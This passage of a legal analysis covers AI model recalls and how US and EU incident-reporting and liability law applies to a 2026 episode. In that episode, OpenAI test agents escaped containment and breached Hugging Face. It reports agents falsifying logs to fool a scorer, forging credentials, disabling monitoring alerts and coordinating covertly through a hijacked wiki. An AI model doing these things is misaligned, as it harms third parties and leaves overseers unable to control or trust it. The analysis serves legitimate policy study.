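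These effects are modest, as one would expect when human error causes most crashes. They are also hard to measure. Manufacturers do not recall cars at random, so a recalled model may have been more dangerous to begin with, and owners who bring their cars in for repair may be more careful drivers. Some of the benefit may also come from drivers taking more care once they know about a defect.

The study's implications for robotaxis are unclear. A software update should have one advantage over a conventional recall, because it can reach the whole fleet, while owners leave perhaps a quarter of recalled cars unrepaired. But a robotaxi has no driver to take more care until the update arrives, and a 100 per cent completion rate means only that every car has the new software, not that the fault is fixed. A mechanical repair usually lasts, whereas a software update can introduce new faults. Waymo introduced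 its school bus fault in an update meant to improve the cars' predictions.

### Recalling a general-purpose model

No American law provides for the recall of a chatbot or the model behind it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled, but does not specify what recalling a model would involve.

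Leventhal's test would transfer surprisingly well to models. The chatbot in the dosage example has more than a trivial number of failures in normal operation. His treatment of misuse also suggests how to deal with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A developer would be responsible for common tricks it could foresee, but could defend itself if someone had spent weeks building an elaborate attack.

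A developer that pays a charge equal to the expected harm from lethal dosage answers will not install a filter that costs more than that harm, but a recall law might require it to. Wright did not let General Motors stay silent merely because few injuries were likely, though he ordered only a warning to owners and accepted that cost can matter in other cases. Recalls are therefore better suited than charges to dangers that regulators can recognise but cannot price.

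A developer that runs its model on its own servers can, like Waymo, change every copy at once. The quickest remedy is to roll back to an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that it endorsed harmful ideas, and the company began to roll it back within days. A rollback works only if the earlier version did not have the fault, and it also removes any improvements the update made, which may include other safety fixes.

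Retraining can fix faults that were present from the start, but it takes longer and may cause new ones. A filter that blocks the dangerous answers is closer to what Tesla did when it disabled rolling stops. The filter leaves the underlying behaviour in the model, and a differently worded question might bring it out. Whichever remedy the developer chose, a regulator would need to test it with questions the developer had not seen, and repeat the tests after later updates. Otherwise it would be relying on the developer's word, as Austin did in November 2025.

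Withdrawing a model would usually be the safest remedy and the most expensive. Hospitals and software companies build products on particular models, and a sudden withdrawal could disrupt them or even endanger patients. Developers often keep older versions available for this reason, so a recall would also have to cover copies that business customers had chosen not to update.

None of these remedies works well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but it cannot update or delete the copies people already have. It does not know who has them, and many will have been modified and passed on under other names. Users who value the dangerous capability have reason to keep the faulty version. A regulator could still fine the developer or make it warn the public, but it could not get those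 copies fixed. Most of the checking that a recall law allows after sale would therefore have to happen before release.

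## The OpenAI breach of Hugging Face under US state law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the attack, so a recall law would have been little use. State officials concluded that California's law requiring AI developers to report certain incidents did not cover this one. In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

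### What the agents did

The agents were taking a difficult test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced their usual safeguards for the test, and that the agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

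The breach caused no physical injury, but the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied some private data and obtained credentials to the company's messaging platform. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

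OpenAI accurately calls the breach a "warning shot". The known harm was limited, but the agents gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters and could have done far more harm.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI writes that its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and that it traced the attack to its agents the next day and told Hugging Face. But the California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face.

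### What California requires developers to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the act lists four kinds of incident.

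| Incident | Harm required | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of property damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None | Disputed |

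A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Nobody has suggested that the breach injured anyone by exposing weights.

The second entry comes from the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only harm that arises in certain ways, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The breach was therefore a kind of event the definition covers, but it involved five datasets and fell far short of the $1 billion threshold.

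OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the third entry also requires an injury. If escaped agents shut down a hospital's servers and a patient dies, the developer must report it. If the nurses manage with paper records and nobody is hurt, the developer has to report it only if the fourth entry applies. The legislature seems to have left out property damage on purpose, because the act's chapter on whistleblowers does include property damage caused by the theft of a model's weights.

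### The falsified logs

Only the fourth entry could cover a near miss. It requires a developer to report a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The requirement applies only if the deception occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

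At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. METR reported 16 days later that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs in about 7 per cent of the transcripts its investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale.

Falsifying a log is plainly deceptive, but it is less clear that the agents did it to subvert OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". METR found that they were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly assumed would check their logs for cheating. OpenAI could argue that scoring a test is different from monitoring a model. The state could answer that the scorer was OpenAI's, and that anyone investigating the agents would have to rely on the same logs. The state may have better evidence in OpenAI's own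 timeline, which records that agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal services on 13 July. Forging a credential is a deceptive way around a control, whatever its purpose.

The act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception more broadly, as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed its test to find out whether the agents could hack the software it had assigned them, so the exception would not cover any deception of OpenAI during the test.

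OpenAI has a better defence under the condition about catastrophic risk. The forgeries METR saw were small, and it is hard to argue that a few doctored log entries made a billion-dollar disaster materially more likely. The act does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. However, OpenAI itself describes the whole incident as evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Courts must also construe the act "liberally" to serve its purposes, one of which is to warn the government when dangerous capabilities emerge.

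Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but it does not bind a court, and the case for a report was stronger after METR's findings than when he spoke. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not settle whether this incident was reportable.

Conduct that OpenAI disclosed later might fit the definition more easily. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI revealed in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were doing ordinary work, so the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents had used deception.

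### Deadlines and the $1 million cap

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

If the breach was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. The state could argue for an earlier deadline because OpenAI admits that one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI adds that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know what this meant. The act does not define "discovering", so a developer might count the deadline only from the day senior staff understand the problem, much as Waymo counted its five days from its safety board's decision.

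The reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must publish an annual summary without names. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that members of the public can also file reports. Hugging Face could therefore have reported the breach itself.

The penalty for failing to report depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The calculation used earlier for consumer products shows how little this deters. Suppose reporting an incident would lead to a pause in training that costs the developer $50 million. Silence is then cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above

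$50 million ÷ ($50 million + $1 million) = 98 per cent.

The $50 million figure is invented, but OpenAI did pause reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The act can also penalise a developer that has had no reportable incident. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. A developer that breaks its framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about complying with it, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

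This part of SB 53 comes closest to penalizing danger itself, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. But a company writes its own framework, so it can reduce its exposure by promising less. Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether a company follows its framework. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

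### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act could not have applied, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, so if that period had started on 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July, 12 days before California's. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

A shorter deadline helps only if the incident is reportable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's, so New York would have faced the same argument about deception if the act had been in force in July.

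The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have covered the breach more clearly. It required a report, even if nobody was hurt, when a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested and the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar test. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the breach. In both states, negotiation produced a law that is easier for companies to apply but omits most near misses.

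### The attorneys general

Attorneys general could investigate without a reportable incident. In August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The attorneys general of Alabama, Florida and Texas signed the letter, but California's did not. The signatories argued that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Although the letter could not compel OpenAI to act, they told it to preserve its records, protect employees who spoke up, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that they were safe.

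Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, and whether the company's failure to ensure the safety of its products poses "an ongoing risk of substantial harm" to Alabamians.

California has gone furthest. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

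The investigation has already revealed near misses that the reporting law did not. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes some of the others listed in the complaint, in which agents took data from Australian government websites and reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. The state still does not know what happened in most of the incidents. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and redacted documents.

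OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The objection that OpenAI was singled out has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. A developer that saw OpenAI publish its findings and then face a lawsuit might publish less. METR acknowledges that it worried, while editing its report, about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators.

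### What California could collect

The title page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the attorney general can sue under it without identifying anyone who lost money. Bonta mainly argues that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested its models in secure conditions under constant oversight.

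The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. As with statutory damages, the total depends on what counts as a violation:

| What the court counts | Number | Total for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Californians who read a misleading assurance | 1 million (invented) | $5 billion |

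The last method has some precedent. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh. The court counted the misleading materials the company circulated, and the state did not have to prove that the materials had misled or hurt any particular patient. A judge can set a penalty below $2,500 per violation and must consider how serious the misconduct was and how much the defendant can afford, so a $5 billion penalty is very unlikely.

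A penalty for deception depends on how far a developer's conduct fell short of its promises, which is a poor measure of danger. Two companies could run the same reckless test, and only the one that had advertised its precautions would owe a penalty. The state can try to avoid this by arguing that the testing itself was unfair, but it would then have to persuade a judge that the risk outweighed the value of the research.

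Public nuisance law deals with the danger more directly by letting the state ask a court to end an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held that three companies that had promoted lead paint must pay to remove it from older homes. The money was meant to protect children from future poisoning, and the companies later settled for $305 million. A similar order against OpenAI could require better containment and monitoring, which would do more than a fine to get the fault fixed.

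The theory is hard to support, however, because lead paint was already in people's houses, while the next escape may never happen. OpenAI can also argue that a break-in at one company violates that company's rights and not the public's. Bonta answers that any system connected to the internet could be next, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

### Practices "likely to cause" injury

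Federal consumer law has a test that fits near misses better. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. Many states tell their courts to take guidance from federal decisions when applying state consumer law, so the test matters in state cases too.

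It is unclear how probable an injury must be to count as "likely". LabMD, a medical laboratory, had left a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients exposed on a file-sharing network. Nobody showed that a patient had suffered identity theft. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission ruled that a practice can be unfair even when the chance of injury is low, provided that the possible injury is large enough, which is close to a rule based on expected harm. A federal appeals court doubted this interpretation the same year, writing that it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. In 2018 the court threw out the Commission's order on a different ground, that it was too vague to enforce, so the meaning of "likely" remains unsettled.

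On the appeals court's reading, the test works for frequent failures but not for rare disasters. Suppose one loss of control in 20 leads agents into somebody else's systems. After 80 such events, the chance of at least one intrusion is

1 − 0.95<sup>80</sup> = 98 per cent,

which is likely by any standard. But the drug trial in Weil's example carried a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe. Nobody would call that likely, although the expected harm was $2 billion.

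The Commission also cannot normally fine a company for a first unfair practice. It obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. A first near miss would therefore bring no fine under federal law alone, while California's $2,500 penalty applies from the first violation.

### What Hugging Face could claim

Hugging Face itself could sue OpenAI because it suffered real losses. The most obvious are the costs of investigating the intrusion and securing its systems again.

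The traditional claim is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee sent six waves of critical emails to as many as 35,000 of its staff, and Intel sued him for trespassing on its computers. The California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against Intel because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor impaired their functioning. The time staff spent reading the emails did not count as damage. The time spent trying to block them did not count either, because a plaintiff cannot claim its efforts to prevent damage as the damage itself.

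Hugging Face has a stronger case than Intel had. Hamidi used the email system as its designers intended, whereas the agents ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers and took control of at least one server. If those programs slowed the servers down or altered them, Hugging Face could probably show impairment. If the agents only viewed and copied files, the *Hamidi* decision would be a serious obstacle, however much the clean-up cost.

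Computer crime statutes make those costs easier to recover. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year, including the cost of responding to the intrusion and assessing the damage. Fifty hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour would be enough. California's computer crime statute has no such threshold and covers the cost of checking whether an intruder changed anything.

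Both statutes require a guilty state of mind. The federal act applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the Californian one to someone who does so "knowingly". OpenAI's staff told the agents to hack an assigned target, and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The federal act also bars civil suits over the negligent design of software, which fairly describes what OpenAI seems to have done. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion would probably have been a crime under the federal act if a foreign state had carried it out deliberately.

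Hugging Face could argue that the agents' intentions count as OpenAI's, as an employee's often count as an employer's. No settled law supports treating software this way. A California statute in force since January 2026 bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but a plaintiff must still prove every element of its claim, including intent where required.

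That leaves negligence, where carelessness is enough. The economic loss rule could block a negligence claim for clean-up costs unless Hugging Face showed damage to its property, though some courts have made exceptions for data breaches.

Even a successful claim would cover only the harm the agents caused, without counting the risk of something much worse. Suppose the clean-up cost $2 million, and a jury thought the test had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm would be $100 million. Weil would add that sum as punitive damages, but it is 50 times the compensation. The Supreme Court usually limits punitive damages to less than ten times the compensation, which here would be less than $20 million.

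### Proposals to amend SB 53

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI made its own proposal on 21 August, although it had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules throughout a model's development.

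The word "could" would extend the definition to some near misses, and the Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify. The definition might still not cover agents that deleted a company's files without reading them, because they might not have compromised anything confidential. It would not cover agents that took over only OpenAI's own systems, because no third party would be affected, or a chatbot that presents a lethal dose as safe.

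Critics suspected OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thought the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI made the same point about costs in 2025, when it was arguing for lighter rules. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

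The moat argument depends on who would have to comply with the new duties. SB 53's framework duties exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less, and the whole act exempts anyone who has not trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. If the new duties had the same limits, they would mostly burden OpenAI's large rivals, which can afford them. Kimura's concern would be more serious if the duties applied to every frontier developer.

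OpenAI made its request ten days before the end of the legislative session, and Politico doubted that lawmakers had time to act on it. When Mission Local later asked about the breach, the governor's spokesperson said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Any bill that did not pass by the end of the session must start again in the new Legislature, which convenes on 7 December.

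SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The act does not require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident", so this process will not address the problem.

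## The same breach under European Union law

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models. Officials in California had concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it there. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the EU's AI Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents.

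### What OpenAI had to report

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models on the market. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

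The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, describes a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of several listed harms. A high risk of harm is not enough if no harm occurs.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines in days for reports under Article 55, while the Act itself does not. The chapter is part of a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed the Code. The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

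| Outcome | Deadline for a first report | Did the breach cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Almost certainly not |
| Serious cybersecurity breach (in the Code only) | 5 days | Yes |
| Death | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days | No |
| Infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Possibly |
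| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | Possibly |

The argument about fundamental rights depends on whose data the agents copied. Some of it was private. If it included personal data about Europeans, the copying may well have broken data protection law, and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Harm to property is harder to show, because the Act does not specify whether breaking into a server counts if the server still works afterwards.

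The case for reporting is much simpler under the Code, because a "serious cybersecurity breach" includes cyberattacks and requires no further harm. A developer could object that the Code also adopts the Act's definitions and gives them priority, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. On that reading, the five-day deadline applies only to attacks that also cause one of the harms listed in the Act. But a company that had signed the Code would find it awkward to argue that it need not report a kind of event the Code names.

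If OpenAI became aware of its agents' involvement on 20 July, the day it says it traced the attack, its first report was due by 25 July. If the breach had been reportable in California, the deadline there would have been ten days later.

The Code also defines a near miss, as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", but does not require developers to report one on its own. A developer must include data on near misses only in a serious incident report, and only if the near misses form a pattern that it can reasonably connect to the incident. It can leave the data out of its first report but must include it in the final report, which is due no later than 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident.

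### Models that are not on the market

The Act's definitions support both halves of Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion. Article 55 binds only providers, and a company is the provider of a model only if it places the model on the EU market, by supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of business. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, it was the provider of one of the two models. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, but the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few safeguards or none. The breach also did harm that probably counts, so OpenAI had to report it.

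Suppose OpenAI had tested only the unreleased model and its agents had done the same things to Hugging Face. OpenAI had not placed that model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points to a further obstacle in Article 2(8), which exempts testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that it owed no report. The AI Office's right to be told about the attack may have depended on OpenAI's decision to include a commercial model in its test, a decision that had little to do with how dangerous the test was.

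The first of two replies is that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and agents that broke into another company's servers were operating in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that leaves its controlled environment. However, the Act's wording counts against his view, because it defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data, and OpenAI had planned no such test.

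The Commission's better reply, given to MLex, is that a developer's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market. It also said it would assess each incident separately. The Act's recitals give some support to counting internal use. They treat a model used purely internally as off the market only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Agents that copy strangers' personal data arguably affect those strangers' rights.

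Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing incidents case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". His concern is reasonable, because a developer has five days to report and cannot wait for the Commission to decide whether the duty applies. An overcautious developer would lose little by reporting anyway, but the rule matters most for developers that are reluctant to report.

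### If the intrusion had failed

Suppose instead that the agents had escaped, found and attacked Hugging Face, but that its security system had rejected their stolen password at the last moment. They would have taken no data and altered no server. OpenAI's containment would still have failed as badly as it did in July, and its agents would have shown the same tendency to attack a third party.

The failed attack is not a serious incident under the Act, even if every model involved is on the market, because none of the harms the Act lists has occurred. The Code probably does not change this, because a failed attack is not a breach. The attack does meet the Code's definition of a near miss, but the AI Office would learn of it only if a later incident led to a report.

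| Version of the attack | Does OpenAI have to report it? |
|---|---|
| Succeeds, with a released model involved | Probably |
| Succeeds, with only an unreleased model | Doubtful |
| Fails, with a released model involved | Probably not |
| Fails, with only an unreleased model | Probably not |

If companies like Hugging Face blocked 19 of every 20 such attacks, the AI Office could expect one report for every 20 escapes, even though the other 19 would be equally good evidence of weak containment. SB 53 is better in this respect because its entry on models that deceive their developers does not require harm. If the agents had forged credentials to get out, California could have argued that a report was required, whether or not Hugging Face stopped them.

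Something close to this variant has already happened. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to each other. They stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. OpenAI still filed a report, but neither it nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. The Commission would not disclose when OpenAI sent it.

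The wiki report is weak evidence that developers will volunteer their near misses, because outside researchers had already found the posts that OpenAI disclosed. A developer's report of a failed attack that only it knew about would be much stronger evidence.

The Commission can also request information from AI companies. It has sent requests to more than 30 of them, according to MLex. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites a report that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where the EU was affected, and how they have changed their safety practices. A company that gives incomplete answers can face a fine. These requests could reveal near misses that no reporting rule covers, but the Commission has to know enough to ask, and the answers may arrive months after the event.

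GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends closing both gaps by making developers report near misses and incidents that occur in training, evaluation and internal use. It also notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to share what they learn with each other. The AI Office therefore relies largely on the developer's account of what went wrong and whether the fault has been fixed.

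### Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the ceiling is

3% × $20 billion = $600 million,

which is 600 times the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a violation.

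The difference would change a developer's decision about whether to report. In the earlier example, reporting leads to a pause in training that costs $50 million, and under SB 53 silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 98 per cent. With a $600 million fine, silence is cheaper only if the chance is below

$50 million ÷ ($50 million + $600 million) = 7.7 per cent.

The Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum fine for one missing report. A fine of $60 million would put the threshold at 45 per cent, which would still give a developer far more reason to report than it has in California.

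Article 55 also requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks and to protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can fine them for failing to do so, even if no incident occurs. If it learned of the blocked attack, it could argue that OpenAI had not contained its agents properly. Such a fine would be an act-based sanction, and it could be large. But the reporting duty does not require OpenAI to tell the Commission about the near miss.

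The maximum fine also depends on the company's revenue rather than the danger it creates. A test with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe has an expected harm of $2 billion, whoever runs it. The developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay at most 30 per cent of that amount, and one with $1 billion would pay at most 1.5 per cent.

The power to fine began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. OpenAI's report was probably due in July, before that power began, so OpenAI would have grounds to contest a fine for sending it a few days late. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* adds that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which gives GPT-4o, the model inside the Kumma bear, more time.

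The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider yet. In November, the Commission was still seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Uuk reported that month on an open letter in which campaigners and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement, up to and including fines and removal from the market.

Accounts differ on whether the Commission can keep a model off the European market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office cannot and that fines are its strongest power, whereas Tech Policy Press lists removal from the market among the Office's powers. The Commission can only request removal, but it can fine a provider that refuses. Scannell is therefore right that a fine is the final sanction, though few developers would refuse a request backed by a $600 million fine.

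### A separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act sets another reporting duty, for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) treats this duty as separate from the one for general-purpose models.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Sharing of information on serious incidents* gives the text. The provider must normally report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred, within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate and take corrective action, and it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause before it has told the authorities. Waymo, by contrast, had updated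 its whole fleet before it filed its school bus recall.

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law protecting individuals that affects people in several countries. The definition includes breaches that are "likely to harm" people's collective interests. If a lender's AI system unlawfully marked down applicants in four countries, the provider might have to report it before the lender had refused anyone. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring reports of near misses, but a dangerous system that breached no other law would not qualify.

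Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed this duty in practice without changing its formal start date. *Article 113*, which sets the timetable, still has Article 73 apply from 2 August 2026. But it delays the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those apply there is hardly anything for Article 73 to cover. *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the old and new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
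|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the final text of the amendments, published by the Council of the EU (2026), a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. That should help the AI Office connect failures of the same model in different countries.

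### The new Product Liability Directive

None of these rules compensates anyone. Compensation comes under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which member states must implement in national law. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes in a device or over the internet. American courts have left open whether software is a product.

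The directive also covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. If a chatbot's messages cause a teenager to develop depression that a doctor diagnoses, he can claim for it even without a physical injury. He probably cannot claim for a few weeks of distress if no doctor finds a disorder.

A claimant must still prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them. The damage can be death, injury, harm to property, or loss of data, but not financial loss alone. The family whose Alexa suggested the penny challenge would have no claim because it suffered none of these. Hugging Face would have no claim either, because only individuals can sue and the directive excludes data and property used only for business. A developer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market, which could protect it when an unreleased model causes the harm.

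A developer could also argue that its chatbot's lethal dosage answer is information, not a product. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the recitals of the new directive similarly exclude information from the definition of a product. The injured user would reply that the defect lies in the software that generated the answer, and that the directive covers software. This seems the better argument, but no court has decided the question.

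### How a near miss can cost money later

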